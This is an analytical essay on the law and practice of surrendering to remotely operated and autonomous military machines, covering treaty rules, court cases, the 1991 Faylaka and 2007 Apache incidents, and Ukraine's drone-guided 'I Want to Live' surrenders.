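# Surrender and other human signals to military robots and autonomous machines

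## Surrender as a signal and the rules that protect it

People use gestures to show armed strangers what they intend. They raise their hands to give up, halt at a checkpoint to obey, or hold out a palm to warn someone off. Increasingly, the signal is received by a machine, or by a person who sees through one. Drones and ground robots attack on battlefields, sentry guns guard borders, and driverless cars share the street with pedestrians and traffic police. Of the signals people send to such machines, surrender has the highest stakes and the most law governing it. A fighter surrenders by clearly showing that he or she has stopped fighting and submits to the enemy's control.

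A soldier surrendering to a small armed drone might climb out of a trench, drop a rifle and raise both hands. The drone's camera may be sending video to an operator some kilometres away, who sees the raised hands and decides whether to hold fire. It is also possible that nobody is watching, and that software on board sorts what the camera picks up into targets and non-targets and attacks the targets. The soldier cannot tell which is happening and makes the same gesture either way. Governments wrote the rules on surrender for soldiers who could see, and usually hear, one another, without considering remote operators or software.

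### The treaty rules

For much of history a victor owed a beaten enemy nothing. The international lawyer Russell Buchan traces how this changed in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018). Roman captors could do as they pleased with those who gave up. Medieval knights had to spare other Christian knights, but not common soldiers. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863 during the American Civil War, forbade troops to refuse "quarter", the old word for sparing an enemy who gives up. The rule rests on the ideas that killing someone who has left the fight gains nothing militarily and that it offends human dignity. The rule also has a practical purpose, because soldiers who expect to be killed even if they surrender have no reason to stop shooting.

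The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 turned the rule into treaty law. Article 23(c) forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered unconditionally ("at discretion") after laying down his arms or losing all means of defence. Article 23(d) forbids declaring that no quarter will be given. Article 40 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, goes further. It forbids denying quarter by ordering that there be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis.

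Article 41 of the same treaty forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious, wounded or sick and so cannot defend themselves. They are protected only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, gives essentially the same definition in Rule 47 of its study of customary law. Customary law arises from consistent state practice and binds states even where they have not signed a treaty. The ICRC holds that Rule 47 applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Killing or wounding a fighter who has surrendered is also a war crime under the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

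Prisoners of war have much fuller protections, but these begin only once a soldier is in enemy hands. The Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes, quotes the legal scholar Michael Cottier's point that the ban on attacking people hors de combat covers the period before then. The soldier beneath the drone is in this period, which may last a long time if no one from the other side is near enough to take a prisoner.

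### Who ought to have noticed

Article 41 protects a person "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. "Is recognized" applies when an attacker knows the enemy has surrendered and fires anyway. "Should be recognized" extends the protection to cases where the attacker did not notice the surrender, or claims not to have noticed, but a competent soldier in the same place would have. Rule 47 includes only the "recognized" wording, so the treaty is clearer about careless attackers.

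The phrase "in the circumstances" works in the attacker's favour. Cottier, also in the Case Matrix Network's collection, reads it to mean that combatants must act on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Buchan applies a similar standard. A soldier who meets the enemy at speed and at night may have no realistic chance of spotting an offer to surrender. A commander who has the enemy pinned down and has binoculars or night-vision goggles may have to look through them before opening fire, provided that looking does not compromise the mission. On this reasoning, better sensors make the duty heavier, and an operator with a zoom lens and several minutes of hovering time has much less excuse than an infantryman rounding a corner.

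### Three questions for an effective surrender

The treaties leave open what a person must actually do to surrender. Most military manuals forbid attacks on people who have given up, Buchan found, yet few of them set out how a soldier does so. From the practice that exists Buchan proposes a test with three questions:

1. Has the person done something positive that clearly shows an intention to stop taking part in the fighting?
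2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the opposing force to discern the offer?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority?

The test is one scholar's synthesis of thin evidence, but it is useful because a surrender can fail because of the gesture, how it is received, or what the person does next.

Because surrender requires a positive act, the person surrendering must make it clear. The law of war presumes that combatants are always dangerous, even when they are resting or losing, so they remain lawful targets until something overturns that presumption. Only they know that they have given up, and a US Army legal handbook quoted by Buchan requires them to make their intentions "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". An attacker therefore generally has no duty to offer a chance to surrender before firing, however hopeless the other side's position. The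 main exception is for aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Once they land in enemy territory, the enemy must give them an opportunity to surrender, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Retreat does not count as surrender. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Defense Department defended its attacks on fleeing Iraqi troops by arguing that a retreating force can turn and fight.

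The burden of signaling surrender has limits. Article 41 protects an unconscious soldier, who cannot signal anything. Cottier argues that no particular signal is necessary where it is obvious to the attackers that their target is out of the fight. Some also argue, though the question is unsettled, that human rights law, which is stricter about lethal force, governs civil-war situations in which a state has enough control to make an arrest. If it does, government forces would usually have to offer a chance to surrender before using lethal force.

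Buchan's main example of the problem of receiving an offer of surrender comes from the same 1991 war. American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi lines and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers, some of whom had been trying to surrender. The official US account was that an offer must come when the other side can receive it and act on it, and that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes certain risks. Lawyers also disagree about whether, for a surrender to count, it must be feasible for the attacker to take the person prisoner. Surrenders to aircraft made that question urgent.

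A person who surrenders must continue to submit to the captor. According to Buchan, someone who raises both hands but then refuses a reasonable order to kneel or stand still has not legally surrendered. The order must not endanger the person who obeys it. During the 1982 Falklands War, the head of the British army's legal service advised that troops still under fire could stay where they were and require surrendering Argentines to come forward, as long as this did not send them into crossfire. These rules assume that the captor can give an order and that the other person can understand it, which is much less likely when the captor is a machine with no loudspeaker than when both are infantrymen.

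### The usual signals

On land, the accepted signal of surrender is to put down one's weapons and raise one's hands. This convention has the broadest support in military manuals. The official commentary on Article 41 adds that a soldier taken by surprise may raise both arms while still carrying a weapon. The signal is awkward for people inside vehicles. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a guide from the Geneva security-policy centre DCAF, suggests that a tank commander turn the main gun away from the capturing troops and have the crew climb out.

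A warship traditionally surrenders by striking (lowering) its flag, and a submarine by surfacing. The signal for aircraft is less settled. According to the same official commentary, the generally accepted signal is to waggle the wings while opening the cockpit. Jasutis and colleagues find no universally accepted standard and recommend using every available signal, such as announcing the surrender by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear. Their advice is safer, because opening the cockpit does not help the crew of a fast jet, and the pursuer may never come close enough to see it.

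The white flag is the surrender signal most civilians would name first, but legally it is the weakest of the familiar ones. Traditionally, it is a request to talk. Buchan found that military manuals from Cameroon, Belgium, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while those of the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire say expressly that it is not necessarily one. The British manual says that the flag's only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action. The ICRC lists raising a white flag as a way to surrender, whereas Buchan concludes that it lacks enough support among states to count on its own.

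People have died because of this ambiguity. At Goose Green, in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines meant to surrender, while another did not and may not have known about the flag. A camera can detect a white cloth relatively easily, but detecting the one at Goose Green would not have shown which soldiers were surrendering.

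### An unclear signal in court: Korbely v. Hungary

Courts seldom have to decide whether a gesture amounted to surrender, but the European Court of Human Rights did in *Case of Korbely v. Hungary* (2008). On 26 October 1956, three days into the Hungarian uprising, Captain János Korbely led some fifteen officers to retake the police building in the town of Tata from insurgents. In the yard, his men aimed their sub-machine guns at a group of five civilians. One of them, István Balázs, said they were unarmed, but a police officer whom the insurgents had disarmed said their leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a gun. Balázs asked Kaszás to hand it over. Korbely and Kaszás began to quarrel, though the subject is unknown. Kaszás then reached into his coat and drew a handgun. Korbely ordered his men to fire and also fired. Kaszás and two others died.

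Hungarian courts later convicted Korbely of multiple homicide as a crime against humanity and sentenced him to five years in prison. They relied on Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for civil wars and protects people who take no active part in the fighting, including those who have laid down their arms. Korbely complained to the European Court of Human Rights that his act had not been a crime under the law of 1956. The outcome depended partly on whether Kaszás had stopped taking part in the fighting.

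The government argued that Kaszás, with the pistol hidden in his pocket, must have looked like a civilian, and that one concealed weapon did not make an unarmed group a lawful target. Korbely's side replied that guarding captured policemen counted as taking part in hostilities, and that once one pistol had appeared, he could not be sure the others had none. The court sided with Korbely on the status of Kaszás. In the passage reproduced by Jasutis and colleagues, the judges held that a person must signal an intention to surrender clearly and unequivocally, by laying down arms and raising hands or, at the very least, by raising hands. They thought it reasonable to assume the same standard applied in 1956. Kaszás had concealed the gun, quarrelled instead of giving up, and drawn the gun "with unknown intentions". The court also doubted whether the Hungarian courts had established the other elements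 of a crime against humanity, and it found that the conviction violated the ban on punishment without law. According to Lexploria, a legal database, Hungary's Supreme Court reopened the case and gave a new judgment in February 2009.

The phrase "unknown intentions" matters because someone had just asked Kaszás for the weapon, and for about a second, drawing a pistol to hand it over looks the same as drawing it to shoot. The court never settled which he was doing. It did not need to, because under the rule the person who creates the ambiguity bears the risk. The judgment gives less guidance on how long an attacker with time to spare should wait for the ambiguity to clear, since Korbely was a few steps from a gun and had no time.

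### Feigned surrender

Attackers have reason to doubt even a clear signal of surrender because people sometimes fake it. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means winning the enemy's trust by falsely claiming a protection of the law of war, with the intent to betray that trust. The treaty's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they deceive the enemy without exploiting a legal protection. The Argentines who fired at Goose Green did not commit perfidy either if they did not know about the flag.

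Perfidy endangers people who had no part in it. Jasutis and colleagues recount that in Iraq in 2003, Iraqis who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American troops afterwards became far more likely to shoot soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to mount a mass suicide attack. Iraqi forces told them to come out in small groups, but the fighters refused. Sri Lanka's army chief said in 2001 that his soldiers took few Tamil Tiger prisoners because the Tigers hid suicide bombers among surrendering parties. An army that kills many enemies and captures few has an obvious interest in giving that explanation, but the fear was probably real.

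### Four steps for whoever reads the signal

A soldier or machine facing a surrendering person must do four things: *detect* the person; *recognise the act*, for instance that the arms are up and the rifle is on the ground; *infer the intent*, including whether the act is a trick, a panic or a misunderstanding; and *respond* so that the person knows the signal has been received.

In a training problem in the DCAF guide, forty enemy soldiers, visible through binoculars at 200 metres, lay down their weapons and start walking towards a trench. At 50 metres, twenty of them break into a run. It is easy to detect the men and recognise that they are unarmed and running, but hard to judge their intent. They may be rushing the trench, or they may be fleeing fire from their own side, which does not want them to leave. Jasutis and colleagues think it relevant whether anyone had told the men to walk.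 They conclude that the defenders may attack the runners but must spare the rest if those clearly mean to surrender. The conclusion about the runners is harsh, given the guide's own innocent explanation, and it shows how much can depend on whether someone shouted an instruction.

The captor's response is the step most easily left out of a technical description. The guide advises capturing soldiers to stop shooting at those who show signs of surrender, keep their weapons trained on them, and tell them to put down their arms and approach slowly. These instructions protect both sides by telling the surrendering soldier what counts as good behaviour and giving the captor a test of sincerity, as in Mosul. A person who gets no answer may reasonably conclude that nobody has seen the signal, and may then run, hide or pick up the rifle again, all of which look like a return to the fight. The philosopher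 Robert Sparrow goes further and treats surrender as a performative act, which, like a promise, changes the relation between two parties rather than merely reporting a state of mind.

The reader of a surrender can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed surrender* is treating someone who is giving up as still fighting, and a person whom the law protects may die as a result. A *false halt* is treating someone who is still fighting as surrendering, which gives the fighter an opening to attack or escape. Perfidy is a deliberate attempt to cause a false halt. The usual reaction to it, as in Iraq and Sri Lanka, is to accept more missed surrenders.

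### Remote operation and autonomy

Both versions of the drone scene need these four steps, but a different reader carries them out in each. A person controls a *remotely operated* weapon from a distance, seeing through its sensors and deciding when it fires. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neither the machine's shape nor the presence of some software shows which kind it is. A drone may fly itself to an area, steady its own camera and draw boxes around human figures, and still be remotely operated if a person decides whether to fire at a particular figure at that moment. The same drone becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator hands that decision over to the software.

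News reports that soldiers have "surrendered to a robot" often overlook this distinction. If an operator is watching, the soldier has surrendered to a person through a camera. The operator can use ordinary human judgement to assess intent, but only from what the link delivers, which may be a small, delayed picture without sound, and may be unable to answer. If no one is watching, software has to detect and recognise the signal, and it either infers intent or acts without inferring it.

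Article 41 protects a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, but it does not specify who should do the recognising. With a remotely operated weapon, this would naturally be the operator. With an autonomous weapon, a person may have made the last decision before the enemy soldier thought of surrendering.

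## Surrendering to aircraft: Faylaka Island in 1991 and an Apache over Iraq in 2007

Infantry can search a soldier who surrenders, tie his hands and march him to the rear, but an aircraft's crew cannot do this while flying, even if they clearly see his raised hands. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft. Two American incidents, on a Kuwaiti island in 1991 and near Baghdad in 2007, show why the answer matters.

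### White flags on Faylaka Island

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US battleships Missouri and Wisconsin used a small unmanned aircraft, the Pioneer, to direct their gunfire. *RQ-2 Pioneer* (Major, 2012), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, describes a propeller aircraft about 14 feet (4.3 metres) long with a television or infrared camera. Its operators sat at a control station up to 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away and watched the video almost live. The Pioneer was unarmed, but Iraqi troops learned that the buzz of its engine usually meant 16-inch shells would follow.

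The best-known account of the surrender is an anecdote in the US Navy fact file *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*. Missouri had used its Pioneer to direct a devastating bombardment of Faylaka, an island near Kuwait City. Wisconsin, still over the horizon, then sent its own Pioneer in low so the defenders would hear it and know they were the target. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The drone's crew called Wisconsin's captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

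Other records disagree about the ship, the date and the number of men. The Navy Department Library's *War Chronology* credits Missouri's drone, gives the date as 1 March and reports that hundreds of soldiers waved white flags after the bombardment of their trenches. A US Navy narrative of the war also names Missouri, places the surrender after the cease-fire of 28 February and calls it the first ever to an unmanned aircraft. But HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation*, a copy of a naval aviation chronology, says forty soldiers surrendered to Wisconsin's drone on 27 February, thinking it had a pilot on board. For that day, a Department of Defense chronology instead reports that Wisconsin's drone spotted two boats fleeing Faylaka, which Navy jets then destroyed. The military analyst William Arkin writes in a blog post, *Drone of the Day*, that his book *Unmanned* has "completely debunked"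 the anecdote, though the post does not give his reasons.

Missouri on 1 March is probably the best-supported version, since two Navy documents agree on it, but they may share a source. The date matters because, in the fact file, the soldiers surrender to prevent the next salvo. By 1 March the battleships had stopped firing, so the crew had to decide what to do with willing prisoners, not whether to keep shelling them. The Iraqis may not have known that the firing had stopped. Westermeyer writes in *Liberating Kuwait*, a Marine Corps history of the war, that Iraqi communications were so poor that some units had not heard about the cease-fire.

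The same book describes the garrison's surrender in a passage headed *Al-Wafrah Forest and Faylakah Island*. On 2 March two Marine helicopters flew over the island broadcasting a surrender message over loudspeakers, and nobody shot at them. The next morning, helicopter crews saw white flags, and the Iraqis gathered in a communications compound. Marines landed at 8 a.m. At 2.30 p.m. Colonel John Rhodes formally accepted the surrender of the Iraqi commander, Brigadier General Abbud Gambar Hasen Almiki. Helicopters took the garrison, 1,405 men by the Navy's count, to the USS Ogden, where the Americans searched and fed them and checked whether they needed medical care. Westermeyer's account of those two days does not mention the drone.

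If the 1 March date is right, about two days passed between the signal and the capture. The Americans could wait because the fighting was over. The Pioneer was remotely operated, so the soldiers were surrendering to its crew, who could see them but could not take them prisoner. Helicopters with loudspeakers had to give them instructions, and Marines on the ground had to take them into custody.

### The Apache and the dump truck

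The crew in the 2007 incident were aboard the aircraft and still fighting. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) dates the incident to 22 February 2007, after a mortar attack on coalition forces near Baghdad. The evidence is a short US military log from a set that WikiLeaks released in October 2010. The BBC's *Excerpts* puts the set at almost 400,000 logs.

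According to a log extract printed by Common Dreams (2010), two men were driving north in a dump truck, allegedly carrying the tripod and tube of a mortar. An Apache attack helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 fired on the truck with its cannon, and the men "came out wanting to surrender". They then got back into the truck and continued north. The crew was cleared to attack, and according to the log, a military lawyer advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". A Hellfire missile missed, and the men ran for shelter. According to Raw Story's summary of reporting by the German magazine *Spiegel*, the helicopter then blew up the shack where they were hiding, and both men died.

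Leigh (2010) reported in the Guardian that Adam Roberts, an Oxford professor and leading expert on military law, called the reasoning behind the lawyer's advice "dogmatic and wrong". Roberts thought that ground forces could surrender to an aircraft, but had to do so clearly and unequivocally. The University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Adam Roberts comments on legality of armed forces killing surrendering targets* adds that he faulted the men's conduct, if they really did get back into the truck and drive off in the same direction.

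Many retellings, including the extract that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism printed and Buchan's summary, leave out the men's return to the truck. Without that detail, the crew seem to have shot two men who were standing by the road waiting for capture. The return gave the Americans another possible reason to attack, because the law stops protecting people who try to escape. However, the lawyer's recorded advice does not rely on that reason, and would have applied equally if the men had stayed beside the truck with their hands up.

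It is also unclear why they drove off. They may never have meant to surrender, or they may have had no sign that the helicopter crew had understood them. The log records no warning or instruction to the men, but such logs leave out a great deal. Channel 4's *Iraq's secret war logs* compared another log with a video of the same attack. In the video, a man gets out of a vehicle and walks into the open with his hands raised before an Apache fires on him. The log records neither his leaving the vehicle nor his raised hands.

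### Does a surrender need someone to take custody?

The lawyer in 2007 was applying a view that some specialists hold. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach law at US military institutions, set it out in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). Surrender conventionally ends with the enemy taking the person into custody. Soldiers on the ground cannot reasonably expect an aircrew to do that, so on this view their attempt to surrender has no legal effect and they remain lawful targets.

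The more common view, which Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte share, is that whether an aircraft crew can accept a surrender depends on the circumstances. A crew with plenty of fuel, no one shooting at them and friendly troops a kilometre away can accept one more easily than a crew under fire deep in enemy territory. They argue that this approach serves both sides, because the surrendering soldier lives and the enemy has one fewer opponent to fight. It also lets commanders refuse when the risk to their own forces is too great, and it fits the historical record, since troops have surrendered to aircraft.

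Custody is relevant in both views, and also in the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Under the manual, an offer of surrender protects someone only if the other side can feasibly accept it, meaning that taking custody is practical and safe. In an example from the manual, summarised by Jasutis and colleagues, soldiers fire an anti-aircraft gun at one aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks. Under the manual, their surrender is ineffective because the second crew cannot land and accept it.

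The DCAF guide rejects the condition because Article 41 does not require that acceptance be feasible. Jasutis and colleagues object even to the manual's word "offer", because it suggests that the other side may decline. They do not think this obliges an army to stop fighting whenever someone raises his hands. If several soldiers surrender while their comrades keep shooting, the battle continues, and the attacker must not aim at those who have surrendered, though they may be caught in the crossfire, as a wounded man might be.

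The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 41 does not bind it as a treaty. This only slightly weakens the guide's reply as an argument against an American manual, because the ICRC's Rule 47 has no feasibility condition either, and as customary law it does not depend on ratification.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of act surrender is. Buchan describes it as an exchange, in which one side makes an offer and the other must accept it if it is valid. According to the ICRC sources that the DCAF guide cites, it is a unilateral act. It makes sense to ask whether the enemy is able to accept if surrender is an exchange, but if it is unilateral, the enemy's ability to take prisoners affects only what happens afterwards. Even Buchan's test, however, depends only on whether the attacker could be expected to notice the offer, not on whether the attacker can take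 custody, and he adds that the rule does not require anyone to detain people who have surrendered.

The anti-aircraft example makes the manual's condition look more reasonable than it is because it combines two difficulties. The crew have only seconds to notice the raised hands, and they cannot land. The lack of time would probably also excuse them under Article 41's "should be recognized" standard. If the aircraft instead circled for ten minutes while the gunners stood in the open with their hands up, the crew still could not land, but they would have had time to see the gunners' raised hands. The custody condition makes a difference only in this second case, which is also the situation of a drone hovering over a trench.

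### Prisoners whom nobody can hold

The law already deals with captors who cannot keep their prisoners. Under Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I, captors who take prisoners in unusual combat conditions that prevent evacuation must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The DCAF guide quotes a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which similarly states that a unit that cannot escort surrendering enemies to a prisoner-of-war camp must release them unharmed, because its obligation is "not necessarily to detain" them but to stop attacking.

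In their guide, Jasutis and colleagues apply this to a platoon that has taken sixty prisoners. Its trenches are full, so the commander sends the prisoners to a building 500 metres away with four guards. When fighting breaks out, he orders the guards back. They cannot bring the prisoners into the line of fire, but prisoners left behind may rejoin the enemy. Jasutis and colleagues conclude that the guards must return and leave the prisoners unharmed, even if some are likely to fight again.

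This is a strong argument against the view that surrender to aircraft never counts. If a platoon must release prisoners it cannot hold, it is hard to see why a helicopter crew may kill men for the same reason. A defender of the strict view could reply that the duty to release applies only to people already in the captor's power, and that a man standing under a helicopter is not. Fighters could also abuse a more generous rule by raising their hands whenever an aircraft appeared and picking up their rifles once it ran low on fuel. They would lose their protection as soon as they resumed fighting, but by then the aircraft might be gone. That is a military disadvantage, though the law accepts the same disadvantage with the sixty prisoners.

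The US manual limits what counts as infeasible. Commanders may consider whether they can take custody of surrendering troops, but they may not refuse a surrender because it would be "militarily inconvenient or impractical to guard or care for detainees". Brian Jones, a US Army major who teaches law, quotes this passage in *Surrender as a Weapon* (Articles of War, 2026). He imagines an enemy who exploits the rule by ordering tens of thousands of expendable troops to surrender at the start of a war, so that the Americans must use their trucks, food and guards on prisoners. He concludes that the Americans would still have to accept the surrenders and should plan for them.

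The manual's distinction is hard to apply to aircraft. An infantry company must accept a surrender even if it has no food to spare, while an aircraft crew may be free to refuse one because they cannot land. Yet the crew might only need to circle until troops arrive, which looks more like guarding a prisoner than taking one. If circling counts as guarding, the manual does not allow the crew to refuse the surrender on grounds of inconvenience.

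### A machine that can shoot but cannot take prisoners

An armed drone can often watch a person for longer than an Apache can, but it cannot physically detain him either. If surrender to an aircraft never counts, the drone's operator need not look for raised hands unless ground troops are nearby, and software that attacks without an operator need not recognise them. An army could then reduce the number of enemies it had to spare by replacing infantry with drones. Nobody could surrender to an army without infantry, so in that case the strict view comes close to a denial of quarter.

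When each case is judged separately, what the operator can find out and do matters more. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte argue that an operator can accept a surrender even through an unarmed drone if the operator can see the person, acknowledge the signal and guide him to friendly troops, as Ukraine has arranged for Russian soldiers. They compare the drone to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners, and point out that twenty soldiers could surrender to an unarmed medic. Once a soldier follows the drone, they say, he is under the operator's control and has surrendered. His captors then owe him food, shelter and medical care, which a drone can hardly provide if the walk takes days.

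This approach would be the hardest for software to follow. A camera might show that someone's hands are up, but not whether a patrol could reach him within the hour or whether the commander was willing to wait. A remote operator can ask, but an autonomous weapon would need to get that information from elsewhere or have a rule for what to do without it.

Under the DCAF guide's reading, the machine has less to do after it has recognised the surrender. It must not attack the person, whether or not anyone can collect him. It could keep watching, call for troops or fly away, and he might escape. The only difficulties are then recognising the signal and noticing if he starts fighting again.

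On this reading, the Faylaka garrison would have been protected once its surrender was clear, although white flags alone might not have made it clear. The two men near Baghdad would have been protected while they stood outside the truck. When they drove away, the crew could reasonably have treated them as trying to escape, so the attack may have been lawful even though the advice was wrong.

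## Surrendering to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The Iraqis on Faylaka waved whatever white cloth they had, without knowing whether anyone was watching. Since 2022, Ukraine has let Russian soldiers arrange a surrender in advance, and it sends small drones to lead them into captivity. More recently, Russians who had made no such arrangement have surrendered to ground robots carrying guns or explosives. Where the evidence is good enough to tell, a Ukrainian soldier saw the signal, usually through a camera, and decided how to respond, although news reports often describe the surrenders as being made to machines.

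### The "I Want to Live" procedure

Ukraine opened a hotline called "I Want to Live" on 18 September 2022, three days before Russia announced a partial mobilisation, according to *«Хочу жить»* (2026), an investigation by the Russian-language website Командиры Провала. Within a few months the project had added drones. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte describe the five-step procedure, as do Jasutis and colleagues.

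The soldier first makes contact by phone, through a website or through a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Staff at a secret location record his details and pass them to military units, giving priority to senior personnel who may have useful intelligence. The soldier can thus state his intent, the hardest thing to judge from a gesture, well before anyone has to decide whether his raised hands are a trick. David Wallace and Shane Reeves, two US Army generals who write on the law of war, report in *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (Articles of War, 2023) that some callers only want to know how to surrender in case they need to later.

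Staff then give him coordinates and a time, so the drone's operator knows where to look and whom to expect. The soldier also knows that the drone he hears is probably the one sent for him, whereas on any other day the same sound would be a reason to hide. Small drones cannot stay in the air for long, so he has to be punctual.

When the quadcopter appears, the surrendering soldier raises both hands and keeps the drone in view. Soldiers use the same signal to surrender to infantry, and the operator can recognise it without special training. Watching the drone also means that the soldier will see the operator's reply.

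The operator replies by moving the drone up and down. Without this signal, a man under a drone cannot tell whether anyone has seen him and understood. The two men near Baghdad in 2007 may have driven off because they received no such reply. A soldier who has not seen Ukraine's instructional video, which explains the signal, could mistake it for the start of an attack. Speech is clearer, and DroneXL (2026), a news site about drones, reports that by August 2024 Ukraine was running surrender campaigns using drones with loudspeakers and microphones. A microphone would also let the soldier say that he is wounded or that there is a mine on the path.

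Finally, the drone flies off slowly in an obvious direction, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops, who take him into custody. If he loses the drone, he must wait for another and follow that. By following, he submits to the captor's authority, which is the last part of Buchan's test, and the operator can check at any point that he is still following.

### Inquiries and surrenders

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte wrote in February 2023 that Ukraine's Defence Ministry had reported 1.2 million inquiries in the project's first months. At the time, they could find only one surrender that the ministry had confirmed, in a video from November 2022. Wallace and Reeves describe footage from the same month in which a Russian soldier throws down his weapon, raises his hands and follows a drone to the place of capture.

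Very few of the 1.2 million can have been offers to surrender. The project's spokesman, Vitalii Matviienko, said in January 2023 that the hotline received 200 to 300 calls a day, which would make at most about 32,000 calls since September. He counted a little over 4,000 requests to surrender across all channels. The 1.2 million probably includes much looser forms of contact, such as visits to the website.

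DroneXL writes that the hotline arranged more than 4,000 surrenders "through drone guidance", probably confusing surrenders with Matviienko's 4,000 requests. According to Командиры Провала, Ukraine had captured just over 10,000 Russian soldiers by every means between the start of the full-scale invasion and the end of 2025, so DroneXL's figure would mean that drones had guided up to two in five of them. A more recent official figure, cited in an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is far smaller. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that more than 100 Russians surrendered over the winter thanks to Ukrainian unmanned systems. His figure covers only one season and may include surrenders unrelated to the hotline, but it makes thousands of drone-guided surrenders hard to believe.

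People were still surrendering through the project in 2026. *«Хочу жить»*, a June 2026 report from Азаттык Азия, Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, described a labourer from Tajikistan who had ended up at the front after the Russian authorities detained him. The project said he was the first Central Asian citizen to surrender through it.

### When protection begins

Wallace and Reeves argue that a soldier who has told the hotline he wants to surrender is not yet protected, even though he has clearly expressed his intention in the ordinary sense. If he goes back to his unit to wait for a good moment to leave, he remains a combatant whom Ukrainian forces may attack. In their view, his intention becomes clear in practice only when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it. From then on he is hors de combat.

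This is a sensible place to draw the line, since a soldier who promises by phone to surrender can still open fire the next morning, and a Ukrainian gun crew cannot know which figure in a trench made the call. But it leaves him exposed on the way to the meeting place, because other Ukrainian units may see only a Russian soldier moving towards them. The unit that made the appointment knows who is coming and why, and would find it much harder to argue that it could not have recognised him.

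Arranging a surrender in advance also resolves most of the dispute over surrender to aircraft. The US manual requires that accepting a surrender be feasible. It gives the example of a soldier who throws down his weapon fifty metres from an enemy trench while his unit is still assaulting it, and who cannot reasonably expect the defenders to accept his surrender. Wallace and Reeves readily call a prearranged surrender feasible, because the captor has chosen the time and place and has troops waiting at the end of the route.

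Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte go further and argue that the soldier has completed his surrender before he reaches those troops. They rely on the Third Geneva Convention, the treaty on prisoners of war, which protects people who have "fallen into the power of the enemy". The law does not specify how close the enemy must be. In their view, the test is whether the operator has enough control over the person, and an operator who can see, answer and guide him through a drone does. They call this "constructive" control, meaning control that the law recognises even though nobody has hold of him. If the drone did not let the operator do these things, the surrender would stay pending until soldiers on the ground took him in.

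A man following an unarmed drone can walk away whenever he likes, so it seems odd to say that he is in anyone's power. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte answer that whether he has surrendered does not depend on whether his captor can prevent his escape. This is convincing for the ban on attacking him, since, as Brian Jones puts the rule, the act of surrender creates the duty whether or not the captor is willing to take on the burden. It is less convincing for the food, shelter and medical care that a captor owes a prisoner. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte do not think that negligently failing to provide these would be among the gravest breaches of the convention, but they advise armies to plan for the problem.

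Wallace and Reeves returned to the subject with Christopher Hart, a US Navy submarine officer. Their paper, *Technologically Enabled Surrender Under the Law of Armed Conflict*, examines the Ukrainian practice and proposes an "adaptive interpretation" of the existing rules. All these writers work or have worked for the US military, and all think the present law is adequate for drones as long as a person flies them.

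### Surrendering without an appointment

Soldiers who have not called the hotline have to find their own way to signal surrender. In 2023, a Russian conscript named Ruslan Anitin was in a trench when he encountered a DJI Mavic 3, a small quadcopter sold to hobbyists and film-makers. Nobody had told the drone's crew to expect him, so they had to judge his intentions from their screen. They dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he followed it out of the trench. DroneXL places this near Kupiansk, while other accounts put it near Bakhmut.

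A more violent case followed in July 2025 in the Kharkiv region. The fullest account is Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, based on a video and an interview that Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade released on 9 July. The brigade's drone operators attacked a Russian dugout that had withstood two assaults. They used an FPV drone, which a pilot steers into the target using the view from its camera, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines with more than 20 kilograms of explosive. The robot blew up at the entrance but didn't destroy the dugout, and the operators were ordered to strike again. As a second robot approached, two surviving Russians put out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.

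The operators saw the sign through a drone overhead and did not detonate the second robot. They flew a Mavic in low and used it to beckon the men out. The Russians followed it and lay face down on the ground, and Ukrainian infantry then secured the position. One operator said afterwards that they had taken the whole treeline in 15 minutes and that "not a single shot was fired", though the attack had involved explosions.

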